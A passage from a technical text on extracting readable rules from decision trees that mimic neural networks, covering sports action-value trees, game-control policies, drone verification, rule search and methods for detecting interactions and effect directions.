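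The whole tree has an error of 0.06, but the rule for long shots typically misses by 0.09. A rule that reports only an average can also hide a change in spread. In the doctoral thesis *Data-Driven Action-Value Functions for Evaluating Players in Professional Team Sports*, Liu (2020) grew a tree to model how much each pass changes a team's chance of scoring next. The tree split on time remaining, and the average effect of a pass was slightly lower late in the game. But a plot of individual passes showed that the spread changed more than the average, perhaps because players take more risks near the end.

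Selection can also make the remaining rules harder to interpret. Keeping only rules that cover at least 10% of shots and have an error of at most 0.05 leaves B and C, which together cover 59% of shots. Both contain the condition t ≥ 5, but the rule for t < 5 is gone, so a reader can't tell what difference the time makes.

Steps 1 to 5 lose nothing except through rounding, so any other disagreement with the network comes from the tree. *NN2Rules* (Lal and Mithal, 2022) avoids that disagreement by reading rules from the network's weights. It divides the possible inputs into regions where each unit's output is a linear function of the inputs, then combines these regions layer by layer. A toy network that classifies tomatoes reduces to "ripe if red and medium, or red and big", and the rules match the network on every input. But the method requires categorical inputs, so someone must first divide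 a number such as time remaining into ranges, and that choice sets the thresholds in the rules. Like other methods that read the weights, it can also require heavy computation, although Lal and Mithal speed it up by how they order the rules.

### Rules from inner nodes

One can also read a rule from a split inside the tree by comparing the average soft labels on its two sides. In the example, shots in the last five minutes average 0.17 and earlier shots average 0.47. Among the earlier shots, those from within 15 metres average 0.53 and longer ones average 0.36, which gives the rule "with at least five minutes left, closer shots are worth more".

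Rules like this are short and can cover many cases, and unlike a single leaf's prediction, they give a direction. However, the two groups may differ in more than the tested input. Suppose the tree splits on whether the home team has an extra skater, which makes no difference to this teacher's output. If shots with the extra skater come from 10 metres on average and the others from 16, the average outputs still differ by 0.06, entirely because of distance. The comparison also applies only to cases that reach the split, so a rule from deep in the tree must include all the conditions above it.

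### The hockey and soccer rules

The rules that Sun and colleagues published in 2020 are of this sibling-average kind. Their data came from the company Sportlogiq and covered the 2018–19 season of the National Hockey League, without overtime, and the 2017–18 season of ten soccer leagues. Each record describes one event and includes the inputs already listed for the hockey network, along with the event's duration, the angle to the goal, the number of players on each side, which team had possession, and whether an opponent blocked the action. The hockey data have 27 types of action and the soccer data have 43. The trees, like the network, received a window of ten events.

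The researchers grew separate trees for shots and passes, and for two quantities. The *action value* Q is the network's estimate of the chance that a team scores next. *Impact* is the change in that value from the previous event:

Impact(Sₜ, Aₜ) = Q(Sₜ, Aₜ) − Q(Sₜ₋₁, Aₜ₋₁)

Here Sₜ is the situation at event t and Aₜ is the action. A team approaching an empty net already has a high chance of scoring, and subtracting the previous value avoids crediting the shooter for that chance.

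The table gives fidelity on held-out cases for trees whose thresholds came from fitting two joined line segments. Sun and colleagues recommend this method as the default because it was the fastest and among the most faithful.

| Quantity | RMSE of a constant guess | RMSE of the tree | Correlation with the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hockey shots, value | 0.1392 | 0.0144 | 0.994 |
| Hockey shots, impact | 0.0569 | 0.0200 | 0.936 |
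| Hockey passes, value | 0.1081 | 0.0096 | 0.996 |
| Hockey passes, impact | 0.0176 | 0.0069 | 0.920 |
| Soccer shots, value | 0.1365 | 0.0051 | 0.997 |
| Soccer shots, impact | 0.1189 | 0.0128 | 0.994 |
| Soccer passes, value | 0.0615 | 0.0100 | 0.987 |
| Soccer passes, impact | 0.0096 | 0.0058 | 0.820 |

The trees copy action values very closely, but most of them copy impact less closely. The error for the impact of soccer passes is among the smallest in the table, yet it corresponds to an R² of only about 0.64, because the network's outputs hardly vary. Impact is probably harder to copy because it is the difference between two values that are often nearly equal.

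To rank the inputs, Sun and colleagues added up the variance reduction from every split on each one. These are the top five for the value of shots:

| Hockey input | Total reduction | Splits | Soccer input | Total reduction | Splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time remaining | 0.0594 | 248 | Shot blocked | 0.0152 | 1 |
| Side-to-side position | 0.0342 | 228 | Time remaining | 0.0071 | 36 |
| Position along the rink | 0.0265 | 153 | Distance to goal | 0.0014 | 31 |
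| Shot blocked | 0.0202 | 12 | Through-ball just before | 0.0008 | 1 |
| Manpower | 0.0120 | 14 | Event duration | 0.0007 | 8 |

In soccer, one split on whether an opponent blocked the shot reduced the variance more than twice as much as 36 splits on time did. Sun and colleagues suggest that time matters more in hockey because hockey has more goals, so the chance of another goal starts higher and falls faster as time runs out.

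They took these rules from the hockey tree for the chance that the home team scores next after a shot:

- The chance is higher when the home team takes the shot than when the away team does.
- For home shots, it is lower with less than 335 seconds left.
- For home shots with more time left, the next split is on whether the home team has a manpower advantage.
- In another part of the tree, the chance is higher when the puck is closer to the net, and for close shots the next split is on side-to-side position.

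The manpower rule includes an input but not the direction of its effect. The time rule is based only on home shots, so it doesn't show how the home team's chances change after a late away shot.

For hockey impact, they report that a blocked shot does less harm when the puck is far from the net, because a block close in wastes a better chance. But the split is on side-to-side position, at 21.88 feet, and in their data this coordinate runs from −42.5 to 42.5 feet, with zero in the middle of the ice. The split therefore separates one side of the rink from everything else, so "far from the net" is at best a loose description of it.

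For soccer, Sun and colleagues report that unblocked shots have higher values than blocked ones, that shots straight after a through-ball are usually less promising, and that shots with a high sideways speed usually have a high impact. The through-ball rule is the most surprising, because a through-ball is a pass behind the defence, often meant to set up a shot. They conclude that through-balls aren't the best way to assist a goal.

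This conclusion is too broad. In their description of the tree, the split on through-balls is on the branch for blocked shots, and their table of inputs shows that the tree has no other split on a through-ball just before the shot. The rule therefore compares blocked shots after a through-ball with other blocked shots. It doesn't cover unblocked shots, which are the ones that can become goals. The two groups of blocked shots may also differ in distance or angle, which the comparison doesn't hold fixed.

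### Rules for playing a game

Each rule that Liu and colleagues extracted from their game-playing trees in 2018 instead gives a range for every input and the average value of each available action within those ranges. The recommended action is the one with the highest average value.

In Mountain Car, the inputs are position and velocity, and the actions are to push left, push right or do nothing. The engine is too weak to drive straight up the hill on the right, so the car has to swing back and forth to build up speed. Liu and colleagues show three boxes:

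- The car is on the left and moving left very slowly. Pushing right has the highest value (−29.4), since the car has almost stopped and can now gain speed downhill.
- The car is near the top of the left hill and moving left faster. Pushing left has the highest value (−25.2), because climbing further stores energy for the final run.
- The car is rushing up the right hill. Pushing right is best because it takes the car to the target.

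The best action in the first two boxes differs although the car is moving left in both.

Cart Pole has four inputs (the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and velocity) and two actions, pushing left or right. If the pole leans right and its velocity is below 0.5, pushing right is better. Pushing right is also better when the pole leans right but is already swinging back to the left, even if the cart is near the right-hand edge, where both actions have lower values. If the pole leans left and is swinging right, pushing left is better.

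A box is more direct than the hockey rules as advice about what to do, because it compares different actions within the same ranges of the inputs, while the hockey rules compare different shots. The comparison is still imperfect, because the average for each action comes from the moments when the player took that action, and those moments can differ a little between actions even within one box.

The boxes also leave out the linear equation in each leaf of these trees, which the printed rule replaces with an average. The boxes are therefore coarser than the tree, and the tree's fidelity figures don't apply to them.

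### How many rules a tree produces

In the hockey shot tree, the top ten inputs account for 725 splits. A tree with two branches at every split has one more leaf than splits, and each leaf gives one rule, so this tree yields at least 726 rules. The soccer tree yields at least 126 by the same count. The published excerpts show only a few splits from each tree.

Trees with one value per leaf can be far larger. Liu grew one to mimic the hockey network's scoring probabilities for all actions, not just shots. It had 12,524 splits on time remaining and 11,797 on the puck's position along the rink. The ten most important inputs accounted for 31,700 splits, so nobody could read the full set of rules.

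Large trees are still common. In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, Farooq and Iqbal (2026) used decision trees to copy networks that control simulated drones. The drones move on a 20 by 20 grid and exchange messages to capture three targets without colliding. Each drone has its own tree, grown from 100,000 recorded decisions. They measured fidelity as the share of moves on which the tree matches the network.

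| Maximum depth | Fidelity | Leaves per drone |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 91.2% | not reported |
| 12 | 95.4% | not reported |
| 15 | 97.9% | about 1,801 |
| 20 | 98.3% | about 4,201 |

With trees of depth 15, a team of five drones has about 9,000 rules, each with up to 15 conditions before merging. Increasing the depth to 20 more than doubles the number of rules and raises fidelity by 0.4 percentage points.

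Most of the rules in this case are for a computer, so Farooq and Iqbal translate the trees into the input language of PRISM, a program that calculates the probability that a system reaches a given state, such as a collision. This changes some of the steps above. PRISM's version of the grid uses whole numbers, so they convert a condition such as "distance at most 3.5" into "squared distance at most 12". They also include each rule's error. If the cases in a leaf agree on the predicted move 94% of the time, the translated rule makes that move with probability 0.94 and otherwise makes a different move at random.

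They suggest tracing the paths to leaves where collisions are likely and extracting small subtrees of 8 to 15 nodes for human auditors. This is a sensible way to select rules for a specific question, but the subtrees describe only the dangerous situations.

The tree's inputs also matter. Trees of depth 15 reached 78.2% fidelity with only the drones' raw observations. Adding calculated inputs, such as the distance to the nearest target and the number of drones within communication range, raised fidelity to 97.9%. A condition on distance to the target can replace many tests on coordinates and is easier to understand.

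### Making the rule set shorter

The simplest way to limit the number of rules is to require more cases in each leaf. Sun and colleagues required at least 100 shots per leaf, so a tree built from 150,000 shots can have at most 1,500 leaves. They note that raising the minimum gives a smaller tree but lower fidelity.

Up to a point, raising the minimum leaf size can make the rules both fewer and more faithful. Liu tested minimum leaf sizes from 1 to 40 on regression trees for hockey. For the chance that the home team scores next, the typical held-out error fell from 0.0183 with a minimum of 1 to 0.0152 with a minimum of 20, then rose slightly to 0.0155 at 40. For impact, the error was still falling at 40. Larger minimums probably help because very small leaves apparently fit quirks of the training cases.

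A complexity penalty during pruning, as in the previous section, also shortens the rule set. Sometimes it makes sense to skip the tree and search for short rules directly. *NeuroRule* (Kodavanti, Shahrzad and Miikkulainen, 2026) does this with an evolutionary algorithm. The algorithm starts with 100 candidate rule sets and runs for 200 generations. In each generation, it scores the candidates by how often they agree with the network, then recombines and randomly changes the better ones to produce new candidates. It discards changes that create a contradiction, such as "age below 20 and age above 30", or a redundant condition, such as "age below 20 and age below 15".

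Several of these rules can apply to the same case, and each adds a weight to the class it predicts. The class with the largest total wins, and a default covers cases that match no rule. A single rule therefore doesn't determine the prediction the way a branch of a tree does, because other rules may outweigh it.

Kodavanti and colleagues tested the method on three medical data sets, first aiming only for agreement and then also aiming to use as few conditions as possible. In the runs below, they trained the network on cases whose measurements all lay in the middle 80% of the data. "Typical" refers to held-out cases from that middle part and "extreme" to the rest. Accuracy is measured against the true diagnoses.

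| Data | Conditions, one goal | Conditions, two goals | Network accuracy (typical / extreme) | Short rules' accuracy (typical / extreme) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 38.6 | 1.5 | 100% / 75.9% | 94.7% / 92.5% |
| Heart disease | 132.4 | 7.0 | 88.8% / 77.7% | 89.3% / 84.8% |
| Diabetes | 102.9 | 5.8 | 74.9% / 69.2% | 72.4% / 69.8% |

The second goal made the rule sets much shorter with little loss of accuracy. Kodavanti and colleagues treat the higher accuracy on extreme cases as a strength. It is one for someone who wants a good diagnostic rule, but it is a problem for someone who wants to explain the network, because the rules can be more accurate than the network only by disagreeing with it. If the rules are right on 92.5% of extreme breast cancer cases and the network on 75.9%, the two must disagree on at least 16.6% of them.

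The network made no mistakes on the typical breast cancer cases, so the short rules' accuracy on those cases, about 95%, is also their fidelity to the network. But a rule set with an average of 1.5 conditions can show very little about how inputs act together. The network may contain interactions that matter for only a few patients, and a search that penalizes every condition will tend to drop them.

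The method can also work without the original data, by drawing random inputs within each measurement's range and recording the network's outputs. In a test with agreement as the only goal, this reduced accuracy on typical heart disease cases from 90.0% to 83.5%. Kodavanti and colleagues suggest that the random inputs covered many regions where the network had little training data, and that the rules reproduced its unreliable outputs there.

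### Querying the rules

Another option is to keep all the rules and retrieve only the ones relevant to a question. *ReasonX* stores each path of a classification tree as a set of linear inequalities. The user adds more inequalities, and the program finds the paths consistent with them.

Take the four rules from the start of this section, and call a shot "good" if its prediction is above 0.5. To find the distances from which a shot with 20 minutes left is good, the program would proceed as follows:

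1. Collect the paths that lead to "good", which are B and C.
2. Add the condition t = 20 to each.
3. Remove any path that now contains a contradiction. Here both survive.
4. Report only the conditions on distance, which are d < 6 and 6 ≤ d < 15.

The user doesn't have to give a value for every feature. In an example from *ReasonX*, a tree classifies a cup of water as liquid if the room temperature plus the warming from a heater is between 0 and 100 degrees. Given only a room temperature of −10, the program returns the range of heating that keeps the water liquid, from 10 to 110 degrees.

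Users can also look for the smallest change that would alter a prediction. A shot from 18 metres with 20 minutes left isn't good. If the time has to stay the same, the nearest good shot is from just under 15 metres. There is no largest number below 15, so the program replaces d < 15 with d ≤ 15 − ε, where ε is tiny, and returns 15 − ε. With three minutes left and the time fixed, the same query has no answer, because every path to "good" requires at least five minutes.

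The answers are exact for the tree, but they hold for the network only where the tree copies it well. A query can therefore include a minimum confidence, such as 0.95, which for a mimic tree restricts the answer to leaves with an estimated chance of at least 95% of matching the network. A stricter threshold makes the answers more trustworthy but leaves more cases unanswered.

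## Reading interactions and directions from the rules

A single rule can't show that two inputs interact. An interaction is a difference between two effects, and each effect is a difference between two predictions, so showing an interaction requires at least four predictions. A rule such as "if t ≥ 5 and d < 15, predict 0.53" gives only one. Its inputs may not interact, because variance reduction, as explained earlier, can put two inputs on one branch when they don't. Sun and colleagues write that their rules "highlight relevant interactions among input features", which encourages readers to infer an interaction whenever two inputs appear in the same rule.

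### Comparing four leaves

Take a teacher with the formula g = 3x₁ + 2x₂, where the two inputs are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1. It has no interaction. A tree with constant leaves, grown by variance reduction to a depth of two, splits on x₁ at 0.5 and then on x₂ at 0.5 on both sides. Each input averages 0.25 below its threshold and 0.75 above it, which gives these rules:

- If x₁ < 0.5 and x₂ < 0.5, predict 1.25.
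- If x₁ < 0.5 and x₂ ≥ 0.5, predict 2.25.
- If x₁ ≥ 0.5 and x₂ < 0.5, predict 2.75.
- If x₁ ≥ 0.5 and x₂ ≥ 0.5, predict 3.75.

All four rules contain both inputs, but raising x₂ from low to high adds 1 whether x₁ is low or high, so the difference of differences is zero.

Now add the term 4x₁x₂ to the teacher. The tree makes exactly the same splits, and only the numbers in the leaves change.

| Teacher | x₁ | Leaf with low x₂ | Leaf with high x₂ | Effect of x₂ |
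|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3x₁ + 2x₂ | low | 1.25 | 2.25 | 1.0 |
| | high | 2.75 | 3.75 | 1.0 |
| 3x₁ + 2x₂ + 4x₁x₂ | low | 1.5 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| | high | 3.5 | 6.0 | 2.5 |

For the second teacher, the difference of differences is 2.5 − 1.5 = 1. Starting from x₁ gives the same answer, because x₁ adds 2 when x₂ is low and 3 when x₂ is high. So two trees can have identical conditions in every rule while only one contains an interaction.

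The difference depends on how far apart the compared leaves are. Each input's average moves by 0.5 across the split, so the product term contributes 4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 1. In a deeper tree that cuts each input into quarters, neighbouring leaves are 0.25 apart, so the same interaction produces a difference of 4 × 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.25.

*Predictive learning via rule ensembles* (Friedman and Popescu, 2008) covers models that add up the predictions of many rules. Such a model can contain an interaction only if some rule includes all the inputs involved, but that rule does not prove the interaction exists. Other rules may cancel its effect, so one has to analyse the whole model. *Fitting Prediction Rule Ensembles with R Package pre* (2017) adds that a rule with several inputs may reflect only the main effects of correlated inputs.

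### Uneven branches

The tree for 3x₁ + 2x₂ is unusually regular because the second input appears on both sides of the first split with the same effect. *On the term ‘interaction’ and related phrases in the literature* (Boulesteix, Janitza and colleagues, 2014), a letter about random forests, describes this pattern as the ideal picture of two main effects. It lists three departures from the pattern that suggest an interaction: the tree may split on different inputs on the two sides, stop on one side only, or make the same split on both sides with different effects.

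Real trees almost always look like this, though. In a limited sample, random variation is enough to change which input is chosen for the split on one side, so the same patterns appear even when no inputs interact. Boulesteix and colleagues knew of no standard way to distinguish interactions from random variation by inspecting the trees of a forest.

A mimic tree has an advantage here, since soft labels contain little noise and one can usually create more cases. But branches can be uneven without any noise at all. Suppose x₁ takes the values 1, 2, 3 and 4 equally often and contributes 0, 0, 4 and 8 to the output, while x₂ is either 0 or 1 and always adds 2. A tree of depth two gives these rules:

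- If x₁ ≤ 2 and x₂ = 0, predict 0.
- If x₁ ≤ 2 and x₂ = 1, predict 2.
- If x₁ = 3, predict 5.
- If x₁ = 4, predict 9.

The input x₂ matters equally everywhere, but the tree makes it look as though x₂ matters only when x₁ is low. On the right-hand side, a further split on x₁ reduces the variance by 4 and a split on x₂ by only 1, so the tree splits on x₁. With one more level, the tree would also split on x₂ at x₁ = 3 and at x₁ = 4, with a gap of 2 each time. An input may be missing from a branch only because the tree reached its depth limit before splitting on it.

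### Equations in the leaves

In a model tree, an interaction appears as a coefficient that changes between leaves. For the teacher 3x₁ + 2x₂ + 4x₁x₂, one split on x₁ gives:

- If x₁ < 0.5, predict 5x₁ + 3x₂ − 0.5.
- If x₁ ≥ 0.5, predict 5x₁ + 5x₂ − 1.5.

The conditions contain only x₁, so a reader who looked for two inputs there would miss the interaction. The interaction appears in the weight of x₂, which rises from 3 in one leaf to 5 in the other. Raising x₂ by 0.5 therefore adds 1.5 in the first leaf and 2.5 in the second, the same figures as before.

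A curved main effect can look very similar. The teacher 4x₁² + 2x₂ has no interaction, but its curve makes the tree split on x₁ here too:

- If x₁ < 0.5, predict 2x₁ + 2x₂ − 0.17.
- If x₁ ≥ 0.5, predict 6x₁ + 2x₂ − 2.17.

A weight changes again, but this time it is the weight of x₁, the input that the tree split on. The effect of x₁ depends on the value of x₁, which means the curve bends. The weight of x₂ stays at 2. So when the inputs are independent, interactions appear in the weights of the inputs *other* than the one in the split.

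Correlated inputs weaken this test. Suppose the teacher is 4x₁² and x₂ is almost a copy of x₁, as "feels-like" temperature is of measured temperature. Since x₁² is then nearly equal to x₁x₂, a tree can split on x₂ instead of x₁ with almost no loss of fit. The weight of x₁ is about 2 on one side of that split and about 6 on the other. An interaction would produce the same pattern, but the teacher does not depend on x₂.

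Friedman and Popescu call such results spurious interactions and suggest a way to discourage them while growing the tree. They multiply an input's score by a number κ greater than 1 if that input already appears higher on the branch, which makes the tree more likely to split on it again than on a near-copy. They advise using the largest κ that doesn't reduce predictive performance. For a mimic tree, the natural measure of performance would be fidelity on held-out cases. The adjustment keeps correlated inputs out of the same rule, but they can still appear on different branches of the tree, and if κ is too large, it also keeps out real interactions.

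### Interactions that the tree misses

The opposite error is also possible. *Exclusive-or* is a function of two yes-or-no inputs that returns 1 when exactly one of them is 1:

| | x₂ = 0 | x₂ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ = 0 | 0 | 1 |
| x₁ = 1 | 1 | 0 |

If all four combinations are equally common, the average output is 0.5 on both sides of a split on either input, so both splits score zero on variance reduction, as x₃ did in the earlier example. Yet two successive splits would copy the function perfectly. *Do little interactions get lost in dark random forests?* illustrates this situation with a diagram. A greedy procedure chooses each split without looking ahead to the next, so it has no basis for making the first one. If any other input has even a small main effect, the tree splits on that input instead.

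Blum, Hiabu and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden Variables unseen by Random Forests*, call this a *pure interaction*, because neither input has an effect on average by itself. Their main example is

10(x₁ − 0.5)(x₂ − 0.5) + x₃ + x₄ + x₅ + x₆

with independent inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1. The product accounts for about two-thirds of the function's variance, yet x₁ and x₂ are the two inputs that variance reduction is least likely to choose. With 500 noisy training cases, tuned random forests had a mean squared error of 0.518. Two methods with other ways of splitting did much better: Interaction Forests scored 0.151 and Random Split Random Forests 0.195. More data didn't rescue the ordinary forests. Their error with a million cases was still larger than that of either alternative with 5,000.

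A theoretical result in *Statistical-Computational Trade-offs for Recursive Adaptive Partitioning Estimators* (2024) supports this. When the target is exclusive-or and there are many irrelevant inputs besides the two that matter, a greedy tree picks inputs essentially at random. The paper proves a lower bound on the tree's expected error that holds unless the number of training cases grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

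These studies concern trees trained on data, but clean soft labels wouldn't help a mimic tree much, because the gap between the two averages is zero with or without noise. Changing how the tree splits does help. Interaction Forests consider splits on two inputs at once, including one that puts "both low or both high" on one side and everything else on the other. Random Split Random Forests try several random splits, each followed by the best split on each side, and keep the attempt that reduces the variance most over both steps.

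Choosing splits by how well the leaf equations fit also works here, as it did for x₃. A single split on x₁ reduces the squared error from 0.25 to zero, because the equation x₂ is then exact on one side and 1 − x₂ is exact on the other.

When the teacher can be queried, one can also change the mix of inputs. If x₂ equals 1 in 80% of the queries instead of half, the average output is 0.8 when x₁ = 0 and 0.2 when x₁ = 1. This gap of 0.6 makes x₁ a good first split, and a split on x₂ then completes the copy. The method works only because the balanced inputs hid the interaction. The apparent main effect of x₁ comes from the choice of queries, and would reverse if x₂ were 1 in only 20% of them.

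### Which way an input moves the prediction

People usually also want to know the direction of an input's effect, that is, whether the input raises or lowers the network's output. One can compare the average outputs of two sibling nodes, look at the sign of a coefficient in a leaf, or change the input in the teacher network while holding the other inputs fixed. These methods can give opposite directions when inputs are correlated.

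Consider the teacher

g = −x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅ + x₆

where every input is 0 or 1, each half the time. The inputs x₂ to x₆ tend to follow x₁: each one independently equals x₁ with probability 0.8.

Raising x₁ alone, with the other inputs fixed, lowers g by 1 in every case. But the average output is higher when x₁ = 1, because the other five inputs then average 0.8 each, giving −1 + 5 × 0.8 = 3. When x₁ = 0, they average 0.2 each, and the average output is 1. This gap of +2 is larger than the 1.84 gap from a split on any other input, so the tree splits first on x₁. The natural rule to write down from that split is "the prediction is higher when x₁ = 1", which is true of the averages but doesn't describe the effect of changing x₁ alone.

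The table shows the coefficient of x₁ in the linear equation that best fits all the cases together. The sign of this coefficient depends on which other inputs the equation includes.

| Number of other inputs in the equation | Weight of x₁ |
|---|---|
| 0 | +2.0 |
| 1 | +1.4 |
| 2 | +0.8 |
| 3 | +0.2 |
| 4 | −0.4 |
| 5 | −1.0 |

Each omitted input adds 0.6 to the weight of x₁, because x₁ partly stands in for it. Only the full equation gives the correct −1, and an equation with three of the other five inputs still has the wrong sign. A penalty on the number of weights makes a mimic tree's leaves easier to read, but it can cause this error by removing inputs from the equations. Once the tree splits on x₁, x₁ no longer varies within either leaf, so neither equation has a weight for it. If all five other inputs are present, the effect of x₁ appears in the constant, which is 0 in one leaf and −1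 in the other.

Boulesteix and colleagues give an everyday example of the problem. Hospitals with clean floors may assess fetal health more accurately, because hospitals with high standards tend to have both clean floors and well-trained staff. Cleaning the floors would not improve the diagnoses. Floors and training also don't interact, because training helps equally whether or not the floors are clean. Correlation between two inputs and interaction between them can each occur without the other.

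The gap between siblings is still the right figure for finding which cases get high outputs from the network. Measuring how the output responds to x₁ itself requires changing x₁ alone, which can produce very unusual cases. In the example, the most common case with x₁ = 1 has all the other inputs at 1 too. Setting x₁ to 0 there gives a combination that occurs in about 0.016% of cases. The formula is exact everywhere, but a network trained on such data would have had almost no similar cases in its training set.

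When features interact, a feature's effect may not have a single direction. In the categorical function that Herbinger and colleagues used, x₂ raises the output by 4 per unit on average but lowers it by 8 in about a quarter of cases. A direction taken from a leaf should therefore be stated with the leaf's conditions.

### What the through-ball rule supports

The soccer rule that shots right after a through-ball are less promising, which the previous section traced to the branch for blocked shots, compares the averages of two sibling nodes. As a claim about the network's outputs, it is probably accurate, because the tree copies the network's values for soccer shots very closely. The difference isn't trivial either. Sun and colleagues list a variance reduction of 0.00079 for this split, which by the formula for variance reduction means that the two averages differ by at least 0.056, and by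 more if through-balls come before only a small share of blocked shots.

The rule doesn't establish that through-balls and blocking interact. The tree splits on through-balls only among blocked shots, which can happen even without an interaction. Checking for one would also require the averages for unblocked shots with and without a through-ball. The rule also doesn't establish how the network responds to a through-ball, because the comparison doesn't hold the other inputs fixed.

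The rule has a more basic problem as advice to players, who can't know when choosing a pass whether an opponent will block the shot that follows. Suppose, with invented numbers, that opponents block 10% of shots after a through-ball and 30% of other shots. Blocked shots are worth 0.05 after a through-ball and 0.10 otherwise, and unblocked shots are worth 0.30 in both groups. On average, shots after a through-ball are worth 0.275 and other shots 0.24, because a through-ball makes a block less likely. Looking only at blocked shots misses this benefit and makes the through-ball seem harmful.

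A tree for shots leaves out the through-balls that never lead to a shot, perhaps because a defender intercepts them. A passer has to consider those too, and compare a through-ball with the other passes available in the same situation. Because of action replacement, some of the tree's training cases are also shots that no player took. And the soft label is the chance that a team scores the next goal, which might come much later in the match, so a low value doesn't mean that the shot was unlikely to go in.

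Changing the previous action in the network's input from a through-ball to an ordinary pass would show how the pass type affects the network's estimate, but not how it affects play on the field. The network learned from matches in which players chose their passes for reasons that the data only partly record. If teams play more through-balls when their attack is already in difficulty, for example, the network could learn to lower its estimate after a through-ball even if the through-ball did no harm. To judge the effect on play, coaches would need evidence from comparable situations in which players made different choices.

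### Querying the teacher directly

There is a simple check on any interaction that a tree suggests, and it doesn't use the tree at all. Take a real case, choose a low and a high value for each of the two inputs, and have the teacher evaluate all four combinations with everything else fixed. If h(high, low) is the output with x₁ high and x₂ low, then

D = [h(high, high) − h(low, high)] − [h(high, low) − h(low, low)]

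is the difference of differences for that case. The table applies this to the two-input teachers in this section, with 0.25 and 0.75 as the low and high values, except for exclusive-or, where they are 0 and 1.

| Teacher | Both low | Only x₁ high | Only x₂ high | Both high | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3x₁ + 2x₂ | 1.25 | 2.75 | 2.25 | 3.75 | 0 |
| 3x₁ + 2x₂ + 4x₁x₂ | 1.5 | 3.5 | 3.0 | 6.0 | 1 |
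| 4x₁² + 2x₂ | 0.75 | 2.75 | 1.75 | 3.75 | 0 |
| Exclusive-or | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −2 |

The curve in the third teacher does not affect the check, which detects the exclusive-or that a greedy tree would miss. The same queries also give the direction of an effect. Subtracting "both low" from "only x₁ high" gives the effect of x₁ when x₂ is low. For the six-input teacher above, this effect is −1 for every starting case.

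A D of zero rules out an interaction only for the values compared. For the teacher (x₁ − 0.5)²x₂, D is zero when comparing x₁ = 0.25 with x₁ = 0.75, because x₂ has the same effect at both. But x₂ has no effect at x₁ = 0.5, and its effect at x₁ = 0 is four times as large as at x₁ = 0.25. Trying several pairs of values avoids missing such an interaction.

The result can also depend on a third input. Friedman (2024), in *Function Trees*, uses a function that contains the term

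15(x₄ + 0.4)(x₅ − 0.6)(x₆ + 0.2)

If one raises x₄ and x₅ by one unit each, D is 15(x₆ + 0.2). This is −27 when x₆ = −2, 3 when x₆ = 0 and 33 when x₆ = 2. Checking only cases with x₆ near zero would show almost no interaction. Averaging D over all cases would also hide the interaction, because the positive and negative values largely cancel. It is better to run the check on many cases and look at the spread of D as well as its average.

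When the teacher outputs probabilities, the analyst also has to choose a scale for measuring interactions. Statisticians often define interactions for yes-or-no outcomes on the log-odds scale, where the log-odds are the logarithm of p/(1 − p). Suppose the log-odds are −2 with both inputs low, −1 with either one high, and 0 with both high. D is then zero on the log-odds scale. The corresponding probabilities are 0.12, 0.27, 0.27 and 0.50, so D is about 0.08 on the probability scale. Both results are correct, so anyone reporting an interaction should name the scale.

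Some combinations of features may be missing from the data. Boulesteix and colleagues point out that a hospital is unlikely to buy advanced ultrasound machines if nobody there can use them, so the data may contain no hospital with the machines but without trained staff. Nobody can work out from such data how the machines and the training interact. A network will still return a number for the missing combination, and the resulting D will look as precise as any other. Before trusting it, one should check that real cases exist near all four combinations.

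For a summary over all cases, Friedman and Popescu proposed the H-statistic. It is based on *partial dependence*: set an input to a chosen value in every case, leave the other inputs as they are, and average the teacher's outputs. Let F₁ and F₂ be the resulting functions for each input separately and F₁₂ the function for both together, all shifted to have an average of zero. Then

H² = Σ(F₁₂ − F₁ − F₂)² / ΣF₁₂²

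is the share of the joint effect that the separate effects leave unexplained. For 3x₁ + 2x₂ + 4x₁x₂ it is about 0.03, so the interaction is real but small next to the main effects. For exclusive-or it is 1. The calculation needs only queries, though with 1,000 cases the function F₁₂ alone takes a million of them. It also averages over the other inputs, so it can understate an interaction that changes sign, as in Friedman's example. *Determining the relative importance of risk and protective factors*, a study of adjustment disorder during the COVID-19 pandemic, calculated H from a full random forest and used a single representative tree only to illustrate how the forest makes predictions. That seems a sensible division of labour for mimic trees too.

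All these checks concern the teacher, which may contain interactions that are absent from the true relationship. In simulations where the true function was purely linear, *Performance and Interpretability Comparisons of Supervised Machine Learning Algorithms* (2022) found signs of an artificial interaction in random forests and XGBoost models but none in a neural network. Such artefacts generally became more common and more severe as the inputs became more correlated. Friedman used a surrogate that closely copied a random forest and found that the forest contained several three-input interactions that were absent from the true function.

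To judge whether an interaction in the teacher could be an accident of training, Friedman and Popescu create artificial data sets with the original inputs but with outcomes that contain no interactions. They train a new model on each and calculate H again. The original H counts as evidence only if it clearly exceeds these values. In a test with 5,000 cases and 100 inputs, this procedure identified the five inputs that interacted and found no evidence of interactions for a sixth input, which had a strongly curved main effect. Retraining a large network ten times, as they did with their own model, could take a lot of computation.

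## Computing interactions from many trees at once

A single tree copies a network badly when hundreds of inputs each have a small effect. Suppose a network adds up 300 binary inputs with equal weights, and each input is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Each level of the tree removes 1/300 of the variance, so a tree of depth 10, with 1,024 leaves, has an R² of only about 0.03. Reaching 0.5 would take a depth of 150, which means 2^150 leaves. A sum of 300 trees with one split each copies this network exactly with 600 leaves in total.

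*Gradient boosting* builds such sums. It fits a small tree to the teacher's outputs, fits another to the remaining errors, and repeats this hundreds or thousands of times. XGBoost, a teacher in experiments described earlier, works this way, but here the boosted trees are the copy. Thousands of trees are too many for a person to read, but a computer can convert their sum exactly into main effects and interactions.

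### Writing a tree as a sum of effects

The conversion is simplest when every input is either on or off. For a language model, the inputs can be the words of one text, each of which is either kept or replaced by a placeholder. Let χᵢ be −1 if word i is present and +1 if it is replaced. Any function of these inputs can be written as a sum of products of the χᵢ, each with its own coefficient. This sum is the function's *Fourier expansion*.

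Take a tree that outputs 1 only when the text keeps both word 1 and word 2. The expression (1 − χᵢ)/2 equals 1 for a kept word and 0 for a masked one, so the tree is

(1 − χ₁)/2 · (1 − χ₂)/2 = (1 − χ₁ − χ₂ + χ₁χ₂)/4

The constant 1/4 is the average output over all four combinations. The terms in χ₁ and χ₂ are the main effects, and the term in χ₁χ₂ is the interaction.

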